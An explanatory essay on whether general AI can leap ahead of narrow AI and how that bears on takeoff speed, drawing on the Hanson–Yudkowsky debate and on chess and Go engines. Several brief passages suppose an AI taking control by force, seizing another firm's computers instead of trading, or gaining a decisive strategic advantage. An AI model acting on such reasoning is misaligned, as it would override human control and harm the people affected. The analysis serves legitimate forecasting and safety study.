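# Can general AI leap ahead of narrow AI, and what would that mean for takeoff speed?

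## General AI, narrow AI and the question of which improves first

A narrow artificial intelligence (AI) system, also called a specialised system, does one task or one family of tasks. A general AI system can do, or quickly learn, tasks across many unrelated domains. Some forecasters expect general AI to improve suddenly while specialised systems stay roughly where they are. Others expect specialised systems to improve alongside it, or earlier, so that no single general system gets far ahead of the tools everyone else is using. The best-known disagreement is between Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects one system to pull far ahead, and the economist Robin Hanson, who expects the rest of the economy to keep up.

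### What makes a system general

The usual example of narrow AI is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It could only play chess. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, is an example of general AI. It can draft a contract, find the error in a program and explain a blood test, and nobody had to write a separate program for each task. It runs on a foundation model, a large model that a developer trains once on broad data and then adapts to many tasks.

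Most AI systems are more general than a chess computer but less general than a person. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that there is "no sharp break between the narrow and the general". Self-driving software has to handle a much wider range of situations than a chess computer does, including pedestrians, weather and road signs. Yet they point out that it could not make a legal chess move even if its cameras could see the whole board. Chatbots are broader still, though Chilson and Schwitzgebel think they are arguably much narrower than people.

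Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks, lies far along this range. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list eight competing definitions in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND. Some require only the level of a typical worker, and others the level of the best experts. Tom Davidson, in the *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), counts as cognitive any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does. A plumber's choice of what to do next is therefore a cognitive task, while turning the wrench is not. Davidson also lets a collection of AI systems count as AGI, so a large enough set of narrow systems could qualify without any one of them being general.

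Can generality be measured? The most ambitious attempt comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They arrived at this wording after collecting, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), more than 70 earlier definitions. They then turned it into a formula:

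$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent, which is any system that takes actions, and μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. A game of chess is one environment, and guessing coin tosses for money is another. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1. K is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. The formula adds up the agent's results over E, the set of all environments that a computer could simulate. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. No computer can calculate K exactly, so the score can only be approximated.

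Deep Blue scores badly on this measure because it excels at chess, which is one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and does poorly everywhere else. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very crude learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten, this learner repeats whatever has brought the best reward so far, and otherwise it acts at random. It would lose to Deep Blue at chess every time, but it scores higher on the measure because it picks up simple regularities in almost any environment.

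Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept the idea of goals and environments but deny that it can produce a single scale. There are very many possible goals and environments, and they see no non-arbitrary way to list and weight them. One scoring rule could give a system 3.56 for general intelligence, but another rule, about as plausible, would give a very different number.

Legg and Hutter partly answer this objection by basing each environment's weight on its complexity, K, instead of choosing weights task by task. Measuring complexity on a different reference computer changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small for any reasonable choice of computer. But the weight depends exponentially on K, so a shift of ten bits changes it by a factor of 1,024, which could easily reverse the order of two agents that are good at different things. The objection therefore seems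 right about rankings, although it does not undermine the idea of breadth. If one system can do everything another does and more, it is more general on any weighting. If each is better at something, as with Deep Blue and the table learner, the only safe comparison is task by task, so a claim that general AI has leapt ahead of narrow AI needs to specify the tasks.

### Takeoff: how fast, and for whom

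Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from modest influence to abilities far beyond people's, and takeoff speed is how long that period lasts. Authors disagree about where it starts and ends. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a modelling paper, measures takeoff from the first AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. In its model, this takes 18 months at full speed, a figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains. Sarma and colleagues summarise his categories as slow (decades to centuries), moderate (months to years) and fast (minutes to days).

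Another common pair of terms is soft and hard takeoff. *AI takeoff*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate took place, defines a soft takeoff as one that lasts years or decades and a hard takeoff as one that lasts minutes, days or months. The entry adds that the jump in capability in a hard takeoff is local, which raises the separate question of who ends up with the capability.

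In a local takeoff, one system or project pulls far ahead of the rest of the world. In a global takeoff, many systems and firms advance together, whether quickly or slowly. A fast takeoff need not be local, and *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes speed from concentration. It uses "concentrated take-off" for an outcome in which one actor has much more powerful AI than anyone else, and "intelligence explosion" for a period when AI-driven feedback makes capabilities grow explosively. This feedback can run across several systems. One firm's AI might design better chips, a second firm might use those chips to train a better model, and a third might use that model to write its research code. All three would speed up without any of them necessarily leaving the others behind.

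A slow local takeoff is also possible, if one project gains a little on its rivals every year for long enough. The speed can change during a takeoff. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* describes a case where progress is gradual until AI is somewhat below human level in general intelligence, then becomes abrupt once AI crosses some threshold.

The most commonly proposed mechanism for a fast local takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the AI that does the next round of improving. Yudkowsky calls the result "foom". *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), an essay on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, contrasts foom with a soft takeoff, in which many sectors of society "update together" as AI improves in small steps. Much of the debate has been about these two scenarios, though other combinations of speed and spread are possible.

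### Capabilities and effects on the world

AI can also take off in the laboratory without taking off in the economy. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* calls the first capabilities takeoff and the second impact takeoff. Its main measure of capabilities takeoff is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. Tasks are weighted by what people earned from doing them in 2020. "Readily" means that the necessary changes to software and working practices would pay for themselves and take less than a year. One measure of impact takeoff is the time it takes for annual economic growth to rise from 5% to 20%.

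The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed another measure of impact, by which takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would involve faster growth than in recent decades, since in Davidson's figures the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

AI's capabilities could take off faster than its effects on the world, or more slowly. Regulation and safety concerns might keep very capable AI out of most workplaces and ease only over decades, which would slow the effects of a fast takeoff in capabilities. Physical shortages could also slow them. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold while technology and the stock of buildings and machines stay fixed. But if rules kept AI out of the economy almost entirely until a system with its own goals took control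 by force, the effects would arrive all at once, after capabilities had been growing for years.

Separating AI's capabilities from its effects on the world resolves some apparent disagreements. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045, who could both be right. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) goes further and reserves "takeoff speed" for the rate at which the systems' intelligence changes, regardless of what people notice around them. Whether general AI can leap ahead of narrow AI is primarily a question about capabilities, but deployment also matters because an AI that stays in the laboratory does not compete with the tools people use.

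### Three things the claim could mean

The statement that general AI could improve without matching gains in narrow AI is ambiguous. It could mean any of the following:

- The general system stays weak at the specialised tasks themselves.
- Nobody can use the general system to build better specialised systems.
- Specialised systems that other people have built stand still.

A general system can stay weak at some specialised tasks, as the table learner does. Even an AGI might play chess only about as well as a typical person, and Deep Blue would easily beat it. But it doesn't make sense for a general system to improve while staying weak at every specialised task. A general system is one that can do many tasks like proofreading, programming and diagnosis, so if it got no better at any of them, it would be hard to say what had improved.

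A general AI might become a much faster learner before it had learned anything in particular. Legg and Hutter discuss the similar case of a young child, who adapts quickly to new situations but cannot yet do many things that an adult can. The AI would still get better at specific tasks, but later.

The idea that nobody could use a general system to build better specialised ones is harder to defend. Building a specialised system involves cognitive tasks such as choosing data, writing training code and interpreting test results. AGI can by definition do nearly all cognitive tasks, so the idea comes close to contradicting the definition. It could be true of a less general system, such as one that is good at law and medicine but poor at engineering. It also holds where the obstacle is not cognitive. For example, a system that writes excellent training code still cannot train on measurements that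 no laboratory has made. In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler expects no such barrier in general, and describes AI services that include developing new services, "both narrow and broad".

The owner of a strong general system might also use it to build excellent specialised tools and keep all of them. Narrow AI would then improve only for the owner, even though the system could improve it for everyone.

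Specialised systems built by other people could stand still while a general system improves. A hospital's image-reading software does not change just because a laboratory has trained a better general model. But its makers can improve it through their own research or by renting the general model, so whether it stands still depends on how quickly they can do either. One project would pull away even if everyone else's tools improved, as long as they improved much more slowly than its general system.

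Whether a general AI can leap ahead of everything else in use is central to the takeoff debate, because its power depends on that lead. Suppose that an AI can find flaws in software as well as the best human experts. If banks and power companies still rely on human security staff, whoever controls that AI can break into many networks. If those companies already run specialised programs that are equally good at finding flaws, most of the flaws will have been fixed before the same AI looks for them. The same reasoning applies to trading, persuasion or weapons design, and rival general systems can reduce the lead just as specialised ones can. A sudden gain in one general system is a local takeoff if everything else stands still, and part of a global takeoff, which may still be very fast, if everything else keeps pace. At the extreme, a local takeoff could give the system's owner what Bostrom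 called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination.

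## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate: can one system outrun the world's tools?

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson argued in a long series of blog posts about whether any single project could gain a lead like that. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and later material, including a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate. Yudkowsky expected a few insights into how thinking works, about ten or perhaps only one or two, to take one AI from below human ability to far above it within weeks or even hours. Hanson expected ability to depend on a huge number of separately built parts, most of them controlled by others, so a project would have to outdo the whole world's tools at once to pull ahead.

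Hanson's picture resembles the Industrial Revolution, which Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates with gears leading to steam engines and steam engines to railways. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later summary of Hanson's views, in which the world economy goes through a transition of roughly a decade at some point in the next few centuries. It may then double every few months, compared with about every fifteen years now. That would still be a fast global takeoff, so the two men disagreed more about how many people and firms would share in the change than about whether AI would change the world quickly.

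### A company that improves its own tools

Hanson opened with an imaginary firm called UberTool. Tools often help people make other tools, sometimes in a loop. For example, better computers help engineers design better chips, which go into better computers. UberTool finds a set of tools with unusually short and strong loops. It keeps the main improvements to itself, uses them to make its own toolmakers more productive, and repeats this until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

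The closest real case Hanson knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. A few years later it lost most of its funding and broke up, having displaced almost nothing. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have made much difference, because good tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually build up among a large community of makers and users.

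Yudkowsky thought Engelbart failed because the feedback loop was too weak. A mouse lets a programmer work faster but doesn't improve the programmer's brain. An AI that found a better way of reasoning could immediately use it to look for the next one. Hanson replied that he saw no reason to think AIs would build on their own gains more effectively than teams of people with tools do.

Engelbart's case is weak evidence about a system that can redesign itself, because his team never had one. It is more relevant to the years before such a system exists, when people still do most of the research and every project depends on chips, software and ideas from elsewhere.

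### Closing the loop

Yudkowsky expected something new because of his theory of optimisation, by which he meant any process that finds rare, good designs among a vast number of possible ones. Natural selection does this for animals, and people do it for machines. In both cases designs accumulate while the process that produces them hardly changes. The evolution of cats, for example, did not make natural selection more effective. Sexual reproduction was a rare exception, and evolution sped up after it appeared. Science has changed how people think, but a scientist's brain still has the same parts as the first farmer's. An AI that could rewrite its own methods of reasoning could change every part of the process.

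He compared this to a bond. An investor who spends the interest collects the same amount every year, while one who reinvests it earns interest on the interest. If *y* is an AI's capability and *t* is time, a general version of the idea is:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = m\,y^{k}$$

The left side is how quickly capability grows. On the right, *m* sets the pace, and *k* is how much having more capability helps in finding the next improvement. If *k* is 0, more capability doesn't help, and growth is constant. If *k* is between 0 and 1, each doubling of capability takes longer than the one before. If *k* is 1, growth is exponential, and capability doubles every (ln 2)/*m* years. If *k* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, until some physical limit stops the acceleration.

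Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving AI would almost certainly either stall or explode, because growth at a pace people could follow would need an implausibly exact law of diminishing returns. The equation doesn't show this. When *k* is 1, *m* can take any value, so a doubling time of ten years doesn't need a finer balance than one of ten minutes.

Yudkowsky's better reason was that computers run so much faster than brains that an AI's progress need not follow a human timescale. At the beginning, though, people do the research and build the hardware, which holds progress to a human pace. It can exceed that pace only as AI takes over those jobs.

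Yudkowsky cited evolution as evidence that improvements would not keep getting harder to find. Natural selection on our ancestors was roughly constant in strength, and their brains seem to have improved at a steady or rising rate. Hanson thought Yudkowsky's whole theory was untested and fitted history badly. It seems to imply that the arrival of humans raised growth far more than anything later did, but Hanson estimated that the arrivals of humans, farming and industry were changes of similar size. Yudkowsky also gave writing a large role in human progress, but Hanson pointed out that few early farmers could write and that what they wrote did little for farming.

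Yudkowsky's partial answer was that graphs of growth over time leave out how much intelligence went into the growth. But nobody has a good way to measure that, and he accepted that such comparisons could support only qualitative predictions. We can't use them to determine whether *k* is above or below 1 for AI research.

### What separates people from chimpanzees

Yudkowsky noted that people and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, yet only people do science. He took this as a weak hint that general intelligence has a threshold, where adding one last component makes a mind far more capable. He guessed that modelling other minds improved our ancestors' models of themselves, that this made language possible, and that language led to politics, which rewarded outwitting rivals. If AI has a similar threshold, a modest design change could turn a mediocre system into one that outthinks everybody.

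The writer Magnus Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, attributes most of humans' advantage over chimpanzees to culture. People can learn language, learn readily from one another and cooperate, and over thousands of years this produced science and technology. Early humans presumably had much the same mental potential as we do, but no science or advanced technology. In a passage that the AI researcher Kaj Sotala quotes in *Disjunctive AI scenarios*, Vinding says that a tribe of thirty people and a group of thirty chimpanzees "rule the Earth about equally little". He concludes that a better brain in one machine would achieve much less than the gap between humans and chimpanzees suggests.

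Culture seems to explain most of the gap between early and modern humans. But chimpanzees have lived alongside human culture without being able to take part in it, so the brain matters too. An AI would also not have to wait thousands of years for a culture to develop. Vadim Kosoy noted in a comment on Sotala's post that it would have humanity's accumulated knowledge from the start.

Vinding also argues that the step from no science to some science, or from no cumulative technology to some, can happen only once, so AI could extend what we have but not repeat the leap. This assumes that no other leaps of that kind remain. A mind that can copy itself in minutes, or redesign its own reasoning, would have abilities that no human culture has had, and how useful they would be is hard to predict.

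Vinding also argues that the range of human ability is wider than people think. Computers took more than four decades, and about a million times more computing power, to get from beating chess novices to beating Kasparov. On the Elo scale, which predicts results from differences in rating, an early beginner scores about 300 and Magnus Carlsen's record is 2,882. Vinding cites estimates that perfect play would score only about 3,600. This is good evidence against the idea that AI must rush through the human range in every skill. It is weaker evidence about how far AI could surpass us, because engineering, unlike chess, may have no ceiling near human ability.

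Hanson objected to the chimpanzee comparison because chimpanzees could not adopt the genes that made humans successful, since species cannot easily exchange genes. People can copy one another, so inventions have spread between societies without the inventors replacing everyone else, and an AI's discoveries might spread the same way. Yudkowsky replied that a person couldn't install a better algorithm in their own cortex. That is true, but a rival AI might be able to use it. The comparison is therefore much better support for the idea that AI could outrun people than for the idea that one AI could outrun all the others.

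### Lumpiness

Hanson uses "lumpiness" to mean the degree to which progress comes in a few large advances rather than many small ones. During the debate, he said the gap between the best competitor and the rest grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when winning once makes it easier to win again. It shrinks when rivals can copy each other, when they share technical standards, and when the leader has to buy parts from other firms. In a later post, Hanson described unusual lumpiness as the main reason he could see for expecting a local takeoff. A team might jump far ahead by finding one very large advance, but not by finding one of thousands of small improvements.

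The disagreement goes back at least to 1998. In a thread on the Extropians mailing list, one participant attributed growth mainly to many small improvements, while another described the history of AI as "a few big wins in a vast wasteland of useless failures".

In *Irreducible Detail*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson explains why he sides with small improvements. In many fields, general theories explain a lot but leave many details unexplained. Thermodynamics predicts how a gas will behave as a whole, but learning the state of each molecule takes enormous effort. Knowing how codes work in general is not enough to break a particular code. Hanson thinks intelligence is similar, and that brains and software are clever because they contain many modules, each good at a limited range of things. In his view, having more and better modules matters more than the architecture that organises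 them. If each module takes a lot of work to build, there may be no grand theory of intelligence for one project to discover first.

Hanson had made a related point about technology in general in his IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*. He argued that a complex device can have thousands of parts, and even a very large improvement in one usually does little for the whole device.

Both arguments assume that someone has to improve the parts more or less separately, which was roughly true of most software in 2008. But a language model learns grammar, chemistry and programming through the same training procedure, and a better procedure can improve all of them together. Hanson may still be right that intelligence needs an enormous amount of detail, but if that detail comes from data and computing power instead of thousands of separate engineering projects, a few organisations with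 enough money can acquire most of it.

Hanson proposed using citations to test whether AI research is unusually lumpy, with more big breakthroughs than other fields. Dividing each paper's citations by the average for its field and year gives nearly the same distribution in most fields. A lumpier field should have a different distribution, but Hanson expected machine learning to fit the usual one. He also thought that a single breakthrough should barely change anyone's mind, and when Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go, Hanson compared it to one large earthquake.

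The citation test has several weaknesses. Citations may reflect a paper's rank within its field, in which case the curve would look the same however large the best advances were. Hanson recognised this possibility but thought it unlikely. The usual curve is also very unequal, with a few papers collecting a large share of the citations, so ordinary lumpiness might let one team get ahead. Small steps can also add up to a sudden result. A reader of Hanson's post gave the example of the first atomic bomb, which needed many separate improvements. None of them produced any explosion by itself, but together they took the yield from nothing to 22 kilotons.

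In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), Hanson distinguishes lumpy innovation from lumpy tasks. A task is lumpy if splitting it among several suppliers would make it much less efficient. He compares this with a firm's choice between making something and buying it. Firms tend to keep work in-house when it needs close coordination with their main decisions or is hard to write a contract for, and otherwise they tend to buy. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to end in a few giant monopolies, and Hanson says most scholars now reject that forecast. He sees the same mistake in the expectation that one huge AI will do everything, and he has some sympathy for Eric Drexler's alternative of many separate AI services.

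Critics of that alternative replied that many services need the same abilities. A legal assistant and a medical one both have to read carefully, reason and understand what a client wants, so it may be cheaper to build those abilities once. If the critics are right, general AI could replace many specialised products. That alone would not give one project the lead, because several firms could each build a broad system through thousands of small improvements and stay roughly level. A local takeoff needs large advances that rivals can't quickly match, however broad or narrow the tasks are.

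### Tools and trade

Vinding goes further than Hanson and denies that intelligence is a single thing. On this view, the ability to achieve goals is a collection of tools. Some are in the brain, such as the ability to recognise faces, and some are elsewhere in the body, such as vocal cords. Others are physical devices, ideas learned from other people, or the network of firms and specialists that makes laptops nobody could build alone. An AI with a better "brain" would have improved only one part of the collection.

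In *When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from the book *Reflections on Intelligence*, Vinding adds that machines already help to build better machines. Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who gives the example of Intel. Its engineers use computers to design faster chips, which then speed up the computers they design with. Intel grew a great deal this way but did not explode, and its growth slowed as it got larger. Vinding expects the same of AI, because even if a million times as many programmers suddenly started working on software, shortages of hardware and energy would soon hold them back, and removing those shortages would take the efforts of the whole economy.

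Intel's loop always ran through human engineers, whose brains did not get faster with each generation of chips, so the example is weak evidence about a loop without them. Vinding's point about shortages still holds, but shortages limit everyone's growth, not just the leader's. A project that already owned enough computers could still gain a lot from better software before it needed more hardware, and the argument from tools cannot settle how much.

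J. Storrs Hall argued in *Engineering Utopia* (2008), which Sotala summarises, that an AI has an economic reason to stay dependent on others. While the AI improves itself, the rest of the economy improves too, so it does best by working on what it is best at and buying everything else.

Suppose that in a day an AI can make either ten improvements to its software or two to its chips. Making one chip improvement means giving up five software improvements. If another firm will trade a chip improvement for three software improvements, the AI should accept, even if it is better than that firm at designing chips, because both end up with more of each kind of improvement.

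This is the standard case for trade, and it depends on the AI respecting other people's property. An AI that could safely seize the firm's computers might prefer that. Trade also doesn't require anyone to sell their best work, so a project could buy chips, electricity and data from everybody while keeping its most important discoveries secret, much as UberTool planned to do. Hall's argument makes it unlikely that an AI would cut itself off from the economy, but the AI could still become richer and more capable than its trading partners.

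Vinding thinks an AI would need those partners for a long time because so much of what people know is tacit, meaning nobody has written it down. An oil worker can handle the controls, and most of us can read a face, without being able to fully explain how. Sotala replies that tacit knowledge is largely pattern recognition, which machine learning is good at. By the time he wrote, computers had overtaken people at recognising faces, and DeepMind's AI had improved power usage efficiency by 15% at Google data centres that engineers had already optimised heavily. Firms that see such gains have a reason to install more sensors and collect more data. Sotala expects that after several decades of this, much of the knowledge needed to run an economy may no longer be only in people's heads.

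Learning from data seems to be a way around tacit knowledge, but only where somebody collects the data. Sotala cites a rule of thumb from Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) that a deep learning system needed at least ten million labelled examples to match people at a task. The reply also partly supports Hanson. If Google's systems learn to run data centres and Amazon's learn to run warehouses, the knowledge has moved from people to machines, but many companies still own it. A new general AI would then face a world full of capable specialised systems.

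Sotala draws a different danger from Hall's work, which is that a whole community of AIs might take off together. AIs that think much faster than people would find each other better business partners. To an AI thinking a thousand times faster than a person, an hour of human work would seem to take about six weeks. AIs would therefore hire other AIs for mental work and people mainly for physical jobs such as manufacturing. Hall imagined an AI economy that grew from the equivalent of 30,000 people to about 5 billion in ten years, doubling roughly every seven months. *Human-AGI Integration and Trade* describes the end point of this idea, where AIs have gradually learned to make everything they once bought from people and trade only among themselves.

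In that scenario, Hanson would be right that no single AI gets far ahead of the others, but AIs would still leave people behind. How soon that happens depends heavily on factories, transport and experiments, which don't automatically speed up when the AIs directing them think faster.

### How the predictions have turned out

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed on several points that later events have tested, though they did not set out to make testable forecasts for the 2020s.

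| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Almost certainly not | Yes | Language models overtook it without using it |
| Which comes first, AI software or computer emulations of human brains? | AI software | Emulations, by a small margin | AI software is far ahead |
| Can AI systems share what they have learned? | Only with great difficulty | Yes, as designs become more alike | Often, with important limits |
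| Do improvements to one system help others? | They mostly stay put | They spread | They spread widely |
| Does human-level AI need enormous computing power? | No, a 2008 desktop might do | Hardware and knowledge matter most | Leading systems use vastly more than a desktop |

Hanson comes out slightly ahead on this list, but the questions are not equally important and some of the answers are open to dispute.

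The evidence on sharing between AI systems partly supports each side. Developers can adapt a language model to handle images, train a small model on a stronger one's answers, and average the internal numbers of two models that started from the same original. But nobody can simply take a fact out of one language model and insert it into an unrelated one, and developers still train many new models from scratch. That is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. For takeoff, though, it matters more whether rivals can catch up, and improvements have spread very effectively from one project to another. Hanson was right on that point, even though people did most of the sharing. For example, the transformer, the design behind most language models, has also improved speech recognition and image analysis.

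Yudkowsky was most clearly wrong about computing power. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the current period of AI, came in 2012, when its makers ran a fairly old kind of neural network on graphics chips. For the rest of that decade, the computing power used to train machine learning systems doubled about every six months. Yudkowsky's defenders say that researchers in 2008 would have learned more from today's papers than from today's chips. That may be true, but without the chips they would still have struggled to train a modern model. The need for so much computing power makes a takeoff from somebody's basement very unlikely, though it does not rule out one led by a company with more data centres than its rivals.

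The failure of Cyc counts against Hanson's general view of AI, as well as his judgement of one project. He admired Cyc because he expected AI to need a great deal of explicit knowledge, assembled piece by piece. Instead, a simple design trained on huge amounts of text turned out to be useful in many unrelated fields. Yudkowsky has since said that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, generalised more than even he had argued it would. He had expected human-level AI to work across many domains, but he hadn't clearly predicted that such a simple design would get so far. Hanson can also point out that the text came from people, which fits his belief that AI would depend on knowledge humanity had already built up.

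It is still unclear whether AI has advanced through a few big insights or many small ones. The transformer was a big idea, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, attributed the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 to many small changes. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson estimated that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. That estimate now looks far too long, but this doesn't help decide the question, because AI can arrive early and still arrive in many places at once.

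Most of the evidence that improvements spread comes from a period when people did the research and published their methods. Hanson listed information leaks among the things that keep competitors close together. If a company kept its methods secret and used its own AI to find new ones, its rivals would have much less to copy.

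## Chess and Go: specialised engines, self-taught engines and language models

Chess is a good first test of whether general AI gets ahead of narrow AI, because hand-built programs, self-taught programs and language models have all played it, and it is easy to tell who won. Rivals in board games also had plenty to copy. In October 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the method behind AlphaGo Zero. Within months, volunteers had adapted it to chess and were building Leela Chess Zero, a free engine (a program that plays chess) that anyone can run.

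### How each kind of program chooses a move

A hand-built engine such as Deep Blue lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each one, its own replies to those, and so on for several moves. At the end of each line, a formula written by programmers scores the position. The simplest formula counts pieces, with a pawn worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. Better formulas also include factors such as the safety of the king. The engine then works backwards from these scores, assuming that each side will choose what is best for itself, and plays the move with the best score.

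A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead, three for each player, leads to about 1.8 billion positions. Engines avoid most of this work with a shortcut called alpha-beta pruning. Suppose the engine has already found a move for White that keeps the game level. It then looks at a second move and finds that one of Black's replies wins a knight for nothing. It can drop the second move without checking Black's other replies, because that reply already makes the move worse than the first. If the engine always looked at the strongest moves first, it would need to score only about 86,000 of the 1.8 billion positions.

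AlphaGo Zero also looks ahead, but nobody wrote its scoring formula. Its neural network takes in the board and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The search then explores one line at a time. At each position along the line, it picks the move *a* with the highest value of:

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(a)}$$

Q is the average result so far of the lines that went through that move, and P is the network's probability for it. N(a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, N is the number of times it has tried any move from that position, and c is a constant that controls how much the search explores. The search therefore favours a move if it has worked well, or if the network gives it a high probability and the search has rarely tried it. In a match, the program plays the move that the search has tried most often.

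The program trains by playing against itself, beginning with more or less random moves. After each batch of games, the training procedure adjusts the network so that its probabilities are closer to the moves the search preferred and its estimates closer to the actual results. The search usually chooses better moves than the network would alone, so copying it improves the network, and a better network improves the next search. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, played nearly five million games in three days, and then beat an earlier version of AlphaGo by 100 games to none. Singh points out in *A big step for AI* that the AlphaGo that defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had needed games by human experts for its training.

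A language model receives the position, or the moves so far, as text. It then predicts the text that comes next, including its move, one small piece at a time. This process doesn't require it to keep an accurate record of the board or list the legal moves, so it can lose track of a piece and suggest an illegal move. Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets them compare moves and consider replies. This is a very slow kind of search. A model may take a paragraph to work through a line that Stockfish, the leading chess engine, checks in well under a millisecond.

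### One learning method, but one game per network

In December 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which used nearly the same method to learn chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Truth From Zero?* (2017) describes it as an algorithm that can take the rules of any two-player strategy game and, with enough hardware, train a network to play almost perfectly. That is a little too broad, because the method was designed for games in which both players can see everything, unlike poker. AlphaZero was still far more general than Deep Blue, whose scoring formula was useless outside chess.

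AlphaZero's fairly general training procedure produced narrow players. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the one that learned chess cannot play Go. "AlphaZero" can therefore mean either the procedure or a player about as specialised as Deep Blue. The player that beat the Stockfish of its day was itself a narrow system, built with a general method.

The method also relied on conditions that few other tasks meet. A computer can simulate a game of Go exactly, using very little computing power, and the rules determine who has won. A program learning to run a company could not practise by running five million companies against each other in a few days.

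After Stockfish was beaten, its developers replaced its hand-written scoring formula with a neural network, as Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) recount in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*. The type of network came from a shogi program, and the developers combined it with the fast search they had spent years refining. *LLMs vs Traditional Chess Engines* (2026) reports that Stockfish 17.1 was rated 3,653 in March 2026 on the CCRL list, which ranks engines by their games against each other. The specialised program caught up by adopting a more general technique, and its developers didn't need DeepMind's permission or hardware.

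### The 2017 exchange

AlphaGo Zero restarted the 2008 argument between Yudkowsky and Hanson. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took the result as evidence that simple, general designs matter more than accumulated knowledge, because AlphaGo Zero played better than people without using anything they had learned about Go over centuries. Hanson's view also seemed to imply that one laboratory could not get far ahead, because adapting AI to a new domain would require many parts from many suppliers. AlphaGo Zero had few parts, and most of them came from DeepMind or published research.

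In about two years, Go programs went from never having beaten a professional to being so strong that playing people was no longer interesting. The speed surprised Yudkowsky too, who wrote that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and that he lost money betting against the speed of its progress. His case for foom had depended on AI improving itself, but Go programs improved very rapidly without any self-improvement.

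Hanson replied that the debate was about whether one system could get ahead of the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at particular jobs. Sorting algorithms order lists far faster than any clerk, and linear regression, which fits a line to data, often predicts better than experts do. Hanson considered AlphaGo Zero an impressive addition to these tools but saw no reason to think it was the last one anyone would need. Most real software combines simple tools in complicated ways, and managing that complexity is usually the hard part.

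Yudkowsky thought Hanson's side now had to assume that the real world contains many facts that even a very fast AI cannot learn quickly. He suggested writing this assumption down and watching for signs that it was false. He offered no equivalent test of his own view, but implied that slow progress in one domain at a time, with help from a large market of suppliers, would have favoured Hanson. Hanson said the best evidence would be how complex strong, broad systems turn out to be. The human brain may be one such system, and future AI would provide others. A reader who leaned towards Hanson said they would change their mind if scientists came to agree that the brain is simple and uniform, or if AI kept becoming more capable over a long period without becoming more complex.

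AlphaGo Zero seems to be better evidence than Hanson allowed, because it replaced a more complicated system instead of just adding a tool. The earlier system used human games and two separate networks, and AlphaGo Zero played better as a result of replacing them. If simpler systems kept replacing and outperforming more complicated ones in broader and broader domains, Hanson's argument from complexity would fail, but a single case in a closed game cannot show that they will.

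The result was much weaker evidence for a local takeoff. Yudkowsky noted that if nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, the reason was either Google's special chips or DeepMind's expertise. Volunteers then reproduced it using donated computing power and the published papers. DeepMind's lead in these games was large but brief, and it might have lasted longer if the company had not published its method.

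### Does a narrow system win at equal effort?

A common argument against powerful general AI is that a narrow optimiser will always beat a general one developed with the same effort. On this view, no single design is best at everything, so an AI that plays chess superbly should trade shares poorly, and an AI that does both should be mediocre at each.

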